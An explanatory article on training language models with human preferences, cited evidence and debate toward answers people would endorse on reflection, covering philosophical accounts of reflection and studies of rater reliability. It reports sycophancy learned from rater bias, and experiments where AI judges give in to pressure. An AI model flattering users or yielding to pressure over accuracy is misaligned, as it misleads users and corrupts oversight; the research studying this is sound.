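# Training language models to give answers people would endorse on reflection, by human preferences, cited evidence and debate

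## What the three methods are and what they aim at

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, evidence citation and debate are three methods for training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on human judgement. In all three, people read a model's answers and say which they prefer, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. People usually make these choices quickly, and they might choose differently if they had more time, saw the relevant facts and heard the arguments against their choice. The three methods are meant to train models towards that better-informed choice. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, listed them together among the techniques of its Scalable Alignment Team.

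### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they run the model over an immense collection of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make correct predictions more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

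Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but only continues text. If someone types "Should I repay my loan early?", it may well produce three more questions, because on many web pages one question follows another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

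Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. It typically changes the network's weights but not its architecture. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on example answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model presumably held less knowledge, so the gain must have come from how it used the knowledge it had.

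The rankings in that project covered only about 33,000 prompts, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, describes the human oversight in fine-tuning as very small compared with the trillions of data points in pre-training. A small number of judgements therefore has to guide the model's behaviour on a vast number of questions that no person will ever check. If the judgements contain a consistent mistake, it will affect the answers to those questions too.

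Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call a model trained this way the policy, meaning a rule for choosing an answer to each question.

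### Why the score comes from people

For some tasks, a program can score a model's answer, for example by checking whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests. Developers now widely use such checks in training, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most questions people ask a chatbot cannot be checked this way.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues had met the same difficulty earlier in robotics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to score how well the egg is scrambled, and a robot trained on a rough formula may score well while ruining the egg. But a person watching can tell good from bad, so the researchers showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. About an hour of human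 time was enough to teach a simulated robot new behaviours such as a backflip, which the people giving feedback could not have demonstrated with the robot's body.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that what people value is too complicated, and too entangled with facts about the world, to capture in simple rules, but that people can often still say which of two particular outcomes is better. Raters are people whom a company pays or asks to compare or score model answers. A judge is a person or model that decides whether an answer is good or, in a debate, which side is right.

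In an invented example, a borrower gives a chatbot a loan contract and asks whether to repay the loan early. The model writes two answers. Answer A is yes, in pleasant prose that compliments the borrower on wanting to be free of debt. Answer B is no, because clause 9 of the contract sets a $900 fee for early repayment and the borrower would save only $600 in interest, a net loss of $300. A rater who has a couple of minutes and hasn't opened the contract may well pick A. After reading clause 9, the same rater will almost certainly pick B.

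### How raters go wrong

In the robot experiments, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average per comparison. That was enough because a failed backflip is obvious in a two-second clip, but a reader can only spot the fee in clause 9 by reading that clause.

Raters most commonly fail by missing an error, and time alone does not prevent this. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In other cases the rater lacks the background to find the error at all. Irving and Askell give the example of judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which takes detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has.

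Raters may also be swayed by an answer's charm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests that raters who are tired, or who find an answer hard to assess, may fall back on the rule that longer is better. It also notes that people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, which may be one source of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user even when this makes answers less accurate. A confident tone can have a similar effect. The paper links these tendencies to a long line of psychological research on snap judgements that people "would not endorse" on deeper reflection.

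These errors matter much more when raters share them than when they are random, because random errors roughly cancel over thousands of comparisons. If most raters lean a little towards warm answers, the lean shows up in the data as a regular pattern, and reinforcement learning finds whatever regularly earns a high score. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes the general problem that when evaluators cannot fully understand what a system does, training may reward behaviour they believe is good, possibly at the expense of what is actually good.

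This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. As Irving and Askell observed, a system that learns from human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best. The company could end up with a chatbot that overlooks repayment fees, even though nobody there wants one, by rewarding pleasant answers in the many cases where no rater looked for a fee.

### DeepMind's 2022 plan

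*DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, May 2022) describes how DeepMind planned to address this. The Alignment Team ran many small projects, while the Scalable Alignment Team took the most promising approaches and tried to make them work on the strongest models available. "Scalable" means that the methods should keep working as models become more capable and their answers harder to check.

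DeepMind's job advert *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment* lists human preference reinforcement learning, debate and citing evidence among the team's techniques, along with red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs on which a model behaves badly. The stated aim is "answers humans would endorse after careful reflection". Endorsement on reflection is the judgement a person would stand by given time, relevant information and counter-arguments, though philosophers disagree about what the idea requires. The advert also says that the uncertainties are about humans as well as machine learning, and the team was recruiting cognitive scientists to run experiments on people.

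DeepMind's plan took as its baseline the recipe already described, pre-training followed by fine-tuning on human judgements, and addressed three ways it could fail. The judgements might be wrong, so the first part of the plan was to help people supervise. The model's reasoning might also be hidden, so that nobody could tell whether a good answer came from good reasons. The second part was therefore to make the model's explanations match its real reasoning. Finally, a model that reasoned well in the cases people had looked at might still go wrong in others, so the third part was to search for failures too rare to turn up in normal use.

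Supervisors were to get advice from peers, experts and wider society, and help from the models themselves, which would explain their answers, cite relevant evidence and argue against their own answers when those were wrong. This is not enough, because an explanation can be a rationalisation for an answer the model reached in some other way. The loan model, for example, might have learned only to advise against early repayment and to find a clause to quote afterwards. Its advice is right for this borrower, and the quotation is genuine, but the same advice would be bad for the next borrower, whose contract has no early repayment fee. A rater who sees only the first answer cannot tell this habit from sound reasoning.

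One might instead try to expose the model's full reasoning and let people read it. Shah and Irving objected that a complete trace might run to terabytes even after compression, and could be far larger if the model relied on shortcuts that expand into very long chains of steps when spelled out for a human reader. People would need help just to find the part that mattered, which leads back to the problem of supervision.

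Even together, good supervision and honest explanations would cover only the situations that somebody examines. A model could handle ten thousand ordinary contracts correctly and fail on the one where the fee is in an annex. Red teaming is meant to find such cases, but a red team can identify a failure only if people can recognise a bad answer or a bad reason.

The three methods belong mainly to the part of the plan about helping people supervise, so on the team's own reasoning, complete success with all three would not be enough to make a model safe. Shah and Irving did expect some spillover, because better help for supervisors should bring more of the relevant considerations into view and so make it harder for explanations to diverge from the real reasoning. They did not support this expectation with experiments.

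### The three methods in brief

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy using comparisons, in which raters choose the better of two answers to the same question. People are far too slow to score every answer the policy produces in training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly raters would score an answer. They then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the loan case, a rater compares A with B, the reward model learns from that choice and thousands like it, and the policy shifts towards whatever kind of answer raters tend to choose.

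Citing evidence gives the rater a passage to check each answer against. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a DeepMind model to attach a word-for-word quotation from a source to each answer. If clause 9 is printed under answer B, the rater doesn't have to read the rest of the contract. An answer counts as supported if its cited passage, read by itself, backs the claim. A supported answer can still be false, because another clause might waive the fee after the third year. The method also doesn't guarantee that the model based its answer on the quoted passage.

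Debate adds an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models argue for competing answers in front of a judge, with each rewarded for winning. The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If one model argues that the borrower should repay and save $600, the other has a strong incentive to find the $900 fee and bring it up. The first then has the same incentive to find a waiver, if the contract contains one. The judge therefore does not need to know in advance where to look.

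The methods can work together. Menick and colleagues used RLHF to train their quoting model, and they suggested that debate might one day supply a reward for quotations that do not mislead. How much help a rater needs depends on the question. Irving and colleagues distinguished tasks that people can demonstrate, tasks that people can only judge, and tasks that people cannot judge unaided because the flaw in an answer is too subtle to notice. The loan question moves from the last group to the second once somebody points to clause 9, because anyone can see that 900 is more than 600. Advocates of debate expect it to be worth the effort in harder cases, where one quotation settles little because the evidence fills hundreds of pages or experts read the same passage differently.

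DeepMind has kept to this view. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its researchers planned to put most of their work on supervision into debate. They contrasted this with accepting flawed human judgements and training the model to generalise well from them anyway. They had more hope of improving the judgements than of controlling how a model generalises from bad ones, and for the time being they based that hope on debate's theoretical properties.

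## Deciding what counts as endorsement on reflection

A developer who wants answers that people would endorse on reflection has to decide which answers those are. Suppose the borrower from the loan example reads clause 9, works out the $300 loss and decides against early repayment. The next day, a friend points out that the borrower has slept badly for a year because of the debt, and the borrower decides that $300 is a fair price for being rid of it. A month later the car breaks down, and the borrower wishes the cash were still in the bank. Each of these judgements followed some reflection. The first and third support answer B, while the second supports answer A, which advised repaying. If a company trained a model on one of these judgements and tested it on another, it would record failures caused only by its own change of standard.

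*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* divides alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want, into subproblems. The first is to find a satisfactory definition of human values, the second is to gather data that fit the definition, and the third is to find algorithms that can learn from the data.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the assumptions behind training on comparisons that RLHF inherited from older fields, including that preferences exist and that people can measure all of them. In control engineering, a reward function returns the same value whenever the same situation recurs, but people's preferences change with experience. Some behavioural economists argue that a "preference" is mainly a researcher's tool for summarising habits, social norms and a sense of duty.

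The answer to the loan question depends on a fee that anyone can look up. Suppose the borrower also has $5,000 in savings, and a brother who wants to borrow it to open a café. Whether to lend the money depends partly on the café's chances of success, which are a matter of fact. It also depends on how much security a person should risk for a brother, which is a question of value with no reference answer to check against. A usable account of endorsement on reflection has to handle both kinds of question.

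### Reflective equilibrium

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls proposed that people test their moral judgements by fitting them together with general principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, describes a simple form of the method. People start from their moral judgements, filter out the unreliable ones and propose principles that would account for the rest. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise one of the two, continuing until no conflicts remain.

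Someone whose brother asks for a loan might first judge that refusing him would be wrong, and then think of the principle that nobody should lend money they can't afford to lose. They can revise either one. They might decide that the principle holds for friends but not for family, or that a kind refusal wrongs nobody. Once their judgements and principles agree, they have reached reflective equilibrium.

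Narrow equilibrium only makes a person's existing views more consistent. Rawls preferred a wide form, in which the person also considers every plausible rival principle and the arguments for each, and may end up with very different views. He doubted that anyone could finish this, so a company that aimed for wide equilibrium would have to decide where to stop.

The filter removes judgements that people make without the relevant facts, while upset, with something to gain, or with hesitation, and those that change over time. It would exclude a rater's preference for answer A if the rater hadn't opened the contract. But the handout raises the possibility that outrage tracks serious wrongdoing better than calm does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint, unconfident pull towards equality. A filter against hesitant judgements would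 discard that pull, which might have changed the person's mind. A company that throws away comparisons on which raters hesitated may lose useful judgements in the same way.

Rawls described one person revising their own views, whereas in RLHF the raters supply judgements about cases and the company supplies the principles. Some philosophers have similarly proposed fitting a theory to the public's judgements about cases. But with this division, the judgements and principles no longer adjust to each other. A rater who never learns which principle the company drew from a judgement has no chance to withdraw it.

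### Advice from a better-informed self

Another family of theories starts from what a person would want if they knew more. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes the version that Peter Railton published in 1986. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and calls the result A+. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

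The roundabout wording guards against a mistake that philosophers call the conditional fallacy. A+ knows every clause of the loan contract, so he doesn't need a financial adviser. If A's good were whatever A+ wanted for himself, financial advice wouldn't be good for A either, even though A needs it. Because A+ is instead advising A, he can tell A to get financial advice.

In Michael Smith's related account, people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. He expected fully rational people to converge on what they would want. If he was right, a company could train towards one target without having to choose whose reflection to use.

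Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, used similar ideas to ask what goal a superintelligent AI should have. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his volition, box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. For humanity, the proposed goal is what people would wish for if they had more knowledge, could think faster, had become more like the people they want to be and had matured further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. It would weigh how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%.

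Yudkowsky also suggested ways, which he called ad hoc, to judge how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Choosing box B is a short distance away, because Fred would agree at once. At medium distance he would need a long education first, and at long distance he would find his own volition incomprehensible. The fee in clause 9 is about as close as box B. The decision on funding the café probably has more spread.

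### Different endings and strange advisers

Accounts of endorsement on reflection are much less useful if reflection can lead to almost any conclusion. Rawls allowed that a person's starting judgements, or the course of their reflection, might affect the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases influenced the judgements of professional philosophers. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Someone deciding whether to lend their brother money for a café might agree after hearing about his years of loyalty and then about how often cafés fail, but might refuse after hearing the same things in reverse order.

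Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that people can also reflect on the psychology of order effects and allow for them. T. M. Scanlon advises people who reach different equilibria to go back to the point where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better choice. If both choices still look sound, both views may be justified. That is a reasonable position in philosophy, but a company training a model still has to decide how to label answers. It could show raters the arguments in both orders and treat any verdict that changes with the order as undecided.

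Another worry is that reflection would turn a person into a stranger to their present self. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of education before he could say how to design an AI, and today's Fred might not recognise the man he became. In the 1990s, Connie Rosati questioned why an adviser so deeply changed by full information should have any special authority over the original person. David Sobel doubted that one mind could hold vivid knowledge of every life open to it, since living some lives changes what the others would be like.

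Railton's version partly answers this, because A+ gives advice for A's circumstances, not his own, so a taste for opera that A+ has acquired needn't affect the advice. But A still has to trust advice from someone he may not understand. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that the informed self can't reasonably want A to want something that would be irrational from A's own perspective, so its advice is limited by the information it could reliably convey. Zhuang (2025) doubts in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that the theory can meet all its aims, which include grounding a person's good in natural facts that don't depend on opinion. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* goes further and argues that hypothetical selves can't settle what a person values unless that person chooses to let them.

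Yudkowsky responded by trusting distant extrapolations less, especially when they recommend action over inaction. He set a stricter rule for ordinary dealings between people. A friend shouldn't extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

The stricter rule seems better for a chatbot. It allows the model to correct the borrower about clause 9, since the borrower would agree on seeing the clause. It doesn't allow the model to press the borrower to refuse the brother for reasons that only a wiser future version of the borrower could appreciate. The drawback is that users who dismiss the evidence will stay mistaken.

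### Irving and Askell's target and experiments

Irving and Askell use "human values" to mean roughly whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and allowing for differences between groups. One could then define the right answer to a question as the one a person would give with their biases pointed out, access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time. They call this reflective equilibrium, although a person with all that knowledge resembles Railton's A+ more than someone following Rawls's procedure.

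They weren't sure that the idea is well defined for real people. They quote Sugden, who says a human being is not a perfectly rational entity encased in an "error-prone psychological shell", so removing a person's biases may not reveal a more rational chooser. They also expected people to go on disagreeing at equilibrium. When that happens, they wanted an AI to choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or to leave the matter to further human deliberation. In the café example, the model could explain what the borrower stands to lose without making the choice.

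The wording of a question matters as well. In a trust game, one player hands over money and another decides how much to return. A community may believe that the second player should return at least half. Asking earlier players how much people should return would reveal this belief, but asking how much most people do return might not.

Nobody can observe a person with unlimited time and knowledge, so Irving and Askell turned to debate, which might approximate one, and proposed testing it with people in every role. Models in 2019 could not yet argue in ordinary language, but the biggest unknown for Irving and Askell was the human judge, whom they could study without machine learning by having two people argue in front of a third. The experiments were meant to find out whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given judge and task. That requires practised debaters, because an honest novice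 might beat other novices and still lose to an experienced liar.

Irving and Askell had tried this informally. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, a single pixel from each. The honest debater usually won by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller regions. Irving and Askell were wary of the result, partly because human liars struggle to invent details quickly, which gives them away. In another game, the debaters argued about theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater had no way of noticing the misunderstanding. Letting the judge ask questions throughout a second debate fixed the problem.

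The experimenters knew the right answer in both games. They usually won't know it for questions of value, but they may still be able to identify a wrong reason for an answer. Irving and Askell describe a study in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical CVs depending on whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. Nobody knows whether a given applicant deserved the job, but most people agree that the name shouldn't decide it. Researchers could therefore test whether debate reduces this bias without deciding who should be hired.

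### What a rater's judgement is for

Defining the target leaves open what raters contribute to it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes extension, evidence and authority as possible roles for raters.

If the raters' job is to apply the designers' view to cases the designers have no time to decide, the company should hire people who judge as its designers do. A rating is then wrong whenever it departs from what the designers would have said, and they can freely overrule it. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI largely took this approach. They wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing raters.

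Raters can instead give evidence about something the designers don't know. If that is a fact, such as a drug dose or an early-repayment fee, the company needs raters with relevant knowledge, and an answer that doesn't match the fact is an error. To learn what a community finds offensive, the company needs a representative sample or people who know the community well. A rater in the sample who disagrees with the majority hasn't made an error, because the company also wants to know how opinions differ. Coyne places Bai and colleagues' 2022 work at the AI company Anthropic in the evidence category because they let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

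When raters have authority, they make the decision. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, a random or representative group to which the company has delegated a choice. The group can then disagree with the designers without being wrong, but its discretion has limits and its view must be reasonable.

The effect of reflection depends on the rater's role. Time and documents make a rater a more reliable source on clause 9, but they can also make that rater less representative of current public opinion, because the public hasn't had them. If a company gives a decision to a representative panel, then replaces the verdict with what it thinks the panel would have said after more thought, the company has taken the decision back, so the panel would need to reflect before it voted.

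Evidence is the obvious choice for the loan question, since the fee exists however people vote. The café question is harder because it depends on the borrower's judgement, and a rater who has met neither sibling can offer only weak evidence of that. The company can still decide how warmly the model should talk about families.

When nobody tells raters which role they have, they are unsure whether to apply company policy, their own view or the community's. Coyne's example is an instruction to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The data then mix all three views, which Coyne suggests partly explains why raters so often disagree. A company might also advertise that independent raters made the decisions while keeping control itself, and so appear less responsible for any harm.

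Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for different qualities. Designers could decide style, knowledgeable raters could check facts, a community sample could judge offensiveness, and a representative group could decide how a model should handle political controversy. This costs more, and someone still has to decide what to do when the results conflict.

### Measurable stand-ins

Researchers have to replace full reflection with something they can observe. Irving and Askell suggested checking judges against other judges, people with more time and experts. Researchers can also show raters the same pair of answers twice, or ask them again after they have seen an answer's consequences. A later judgement is not necessarily better, because, given the drift that Lambert and colleagues describe, the person may have changed without learning anything relevant.

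A group's judgment can be more or less accurate than its members' individual judgments. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, but this falls to about 35% if each is right only 40% of the time. Discussion can improve on a vote by spreading information, but it can also spread one person's mistake.

The stand-ins fail in different ways, so agreement between several of them is better evidence than any one alone.

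| Stand-in | Should the borrower repay the loan early? | Should the borrower lend to the brother? |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's answer | A loan specialist knows to look for fees and waivers, but may overlook what being free of debt is worth to this borrower. | An accountant can estimate the café's chances, but has no special knowledge of what one sibling owes another. |
| More time | The rater can read the whole contract, but may still miss the clause, and gains little without a copy. | Guilt or excitement can fade, but the borrower may spend the time finding excuses for the first choice. |
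| Access to sources | The rater sees clause 9, but not a waiver in a document that nobody supplied. | The business plan and the brother's record on past debts inform the choice, but no document weighs loyalty against security. |
| Hindsight | The $900 charge appears on a statement, but an unrelated stroke of luck may make a bad decision look good. | The borrower knows how living with the choice feels, but never sees the alternative, and the café's luck colours the verdict. |
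| Consistency on repetition | Switching between A and B reveals an unreliable rater, but someone who never reads the contract can pick A every time. | A verdict that flips with the wording is suspect, but a fixed prejudice passes the test and a thoughtful change of mind fails it. |
| Group deliberation | One member who finds the fee can show the others, but a confident member may persuade them that it doesn't apply. | Others may raise considerations that the borrower missed, but agreement may reflect social pressure, and the group doesn't have to live with the result. |

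## Collecting human comparisons of answers

Most RLHF data come from one person reading two answers to a question once and recording which is better, a much simpler process than any of these stand-ins for reflection.

### From a question to a recorded choice

First, staff or raters write a set of questions, or the company takes them from its users. If none of the questions includes a contract, the comparisons can't teach a model to read contracts. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert asks whether the person who writes a question should also compare the answers. Having one person do both may encourage sycophancy, but separating the jobs is hard in a long conversation because the writer needs a chosen answer before continuing.

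The model then writes two or more answers to each question. Developers prefer to use the model they are training, or a closely related one, because comparisons of another model's answers may not cover the mistakes this one makes. The preferred answer can still be wrong, because the rater only judges it against the others. If both answers wrongly tell the borrower to repay early, the rater can only pick the better-written one.

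Raters need instructions, which can be long documents that list many priorities and awkward cases. The instructions should also specify whether raters should apply the company's view, report a fact or make their own decision. Many companies hire raters through specialist firms. According to Lambert, a fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with a batch of comparisons arriving each week. The team spends the first weeks mostly on calibration and expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

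Raters often record their choice on a five-point scale: A is much better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is much better. Anthropic's early work used eight options and no tie, so raters had to favor one answer. Developers often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the winner, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

Finally, researchers have to clean the data. They usually randomise which answer appears first and include test questions with known answers to catch people who aren't reading. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and the researchers dropped 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or odd behaviour.

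### The main choices

A rater can compare two answers or give each a score, say from 1 to 5. Comparing is usually easier, and it avoids the problem that one person's 3 is another's 4. Scores, however, show when both answers are bad. Scoring also takes fewer judgements when there are many answers, since ten scores imply a ranking of ten answers, while comparing every pair would take 45 judgements. Developers commonly train on comparisons and keep any scores as extra information.

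**Lay or expert raters.** Specialists know where to look for errors, but they are scarcer than lay raters. Lambert reports that teams have to book raters for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Lay raters are a better choice for judging whether ordinary readers can follow an answer. For personal questions, the best rater may be the person who asked. In the ChatGPT study, a language model that saw the user's personal information predicted the user's choice only 59.6% of the time, even though the test included only pairs on which the user had a strong preference.

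**One verdict or several.** An overall verdict is quick and lets the rater weigh everything together, but it doesn't show why the rater chose an answer. A rater who picks answer A on the loan may like its tone or believe its advice, and a developer would want to reward only the first reason. Separate questions about accuracy, clarity and tone would show which reason applied. DeepMind went further with its chatbot Sparrow and asked raters about one rule at a time.

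People also agree more on some questions than on others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.61 on similarity of form but only 0.33 on similarity of meaning. These ratings were not preferences, but a single verdict on an answer could easily also combine a question people tend to agree on with one they don't.

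In a hundred hours, raters can make 3,000 comparisons at two minutes each, or 300 at twenty minutes each. Working quickly is better when errors are random, because the raters cover ten times as many questions, but not when everyone in a hurry makes the same mistake. It is probably best to vary the time, allowing a minute to compare two versions of a birthday message and twenty minutes to compare advice on a contract.

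### What agreement measures

Teams usually judge the quality of comparisons by how often raters agree. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% among people who compared 300 pairs of answers with a tie option. Some of that agreement may be due to chance, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time if ties were not allowed.

How researchers count ties can greatly change the agreement rate. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time but picked opposite sides in only 10% of cases. In most of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. An agreement rate means little unless the researchers say whether they counted such cases as disagreements.

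Pooling many raters makes the data look even more consistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how people react to advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human data into random halves, estimated overall preferences from each half, and found a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. A second sample of similar raters would therefore probably give the same averages, but it would also repeat any mistake that such raters share.

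*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of whether people make the same choice twice. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

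If a rater has one settled preference per pair, and each recorded choice independently misses it 20% of the time, both choices will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, which gives the observed 68% agreement. Under this simple model, about one label in five would be wrong. The estimate is very rough, because the sample is tiny and some of the changes may have been moves to a tie. People are not always this inconsistent. When raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. They were judging similarity, which may be a more stable task than choosing a preferred answer.

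### Choice blindness

People can change their choice within three days, and they may also fail to notice when someone else changes it. In choice-blindness experiments, psychologists secretly replace the option a person picked with the one they rejected. When researchers first did this with photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports three experiments on what this means for RLHF, one on people, one on language models acting as judges and one on reward models.

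In the first experiment, fifty paid participants each compared 20 pairs of short answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the comparisons, a second page showed the chosen answer by itself and asked for a reason. Four times per participant, this page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The second page showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

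The experiment is better evidence about people's reasons than about their choices. Participants readily defended an answer they had rejected minutes before, so a plausible written reason does little to show that a choice was considered. But this doesn't mean that 91% of comparisons are worthless. The swap came after the participant had chosen, and ordinary data collection would already have recorded the original choice. Participants also couldn't compare the answers again on the second page, and a swap counted as detected only if they wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had picked. Some evidently noticed and kept quiet, since nine who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

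Companies increasingly use language models in place of raters, and the second experiment tested fifteen such models, all older than the strongest models of late 2026. Each model judged 200 pairs, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. In a variant where the model's first reply gave its choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Apparently some models had detected the switch only because their reasons were still in the conversation.

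The models gave in much more often under open pressure. When Wu described the choice correctly but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the condition for two others. A company that asks a model for one verdict and never argues with it would not face this problem directly.

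For the third experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons after reversing some of the labels. The gap between a reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers measures how clearly the model separates them. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap in a model with 86 million weights, while a model with 2 billion weights needed 33% reversed for the same drop. The usual quality check, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, barely changed when few labels were reversed. With 10% reversed, it fell by less than one percentage point in the smaller model.

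The harm depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps did little harm to the reward models, but reversing those on the 30% with the narrowest gaps made them lose almost everything they had learned. This is worrying because raters change their minds most on close calls. However, Wu reversed every label in that group, while real raters who are torn between two answers would presumably get about half of them right, which should do less harm.

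Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, which was inevitable because such labels contain no information. More usefully, Wu found that the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a team watching only those scores would have believed the answers were improving.

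### Whether there is a preference to record

Training on comparisons assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters' preferences gives a meaningful result. Researchers have debated the last assumption at length, particularly how to treat people with different values. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers must first establish the other two, because combining preferences is pointless if people don't have them.

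Survey researchers have studied for sixty years whether people's answers reflect settled opinions. In 1964 Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers at one time hardly predicted their answers to the same question later. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps out of politeness. Later work showed that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

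A rating might therefore reflect a genuine preference, a preference the rater constructed on the spot, a measurement fault such as a misread task, or no attitude at all. Ghafouri and colleagues would train on the genuine preferences, improve the question when raters construct their preferences, fix the task when it misleads them, and discard or downweight ratings with no attitude behind them.

To sort ratings in this way, they propose checking raters against themselves:

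- Show a rater the same item again later. A large change, especially on trivial content, suggests that there was no attitude to measure.
- Reword the item without changing its meaning. If the verdict changes, the rater probably constructed it from the wording.
- Reverse the order of the answers. A rater who keeps picking whichever comes first is probably settling for the first acceptable one.
- Ask several questions that turn on the same value, such as the loan to the brother and another to a sister who is behind on her rent, and see whether the verdicts fit together.

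Raters can pass all of these checks and still interpret the same word differently. One may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean comforting. Detecting this requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups use the word.

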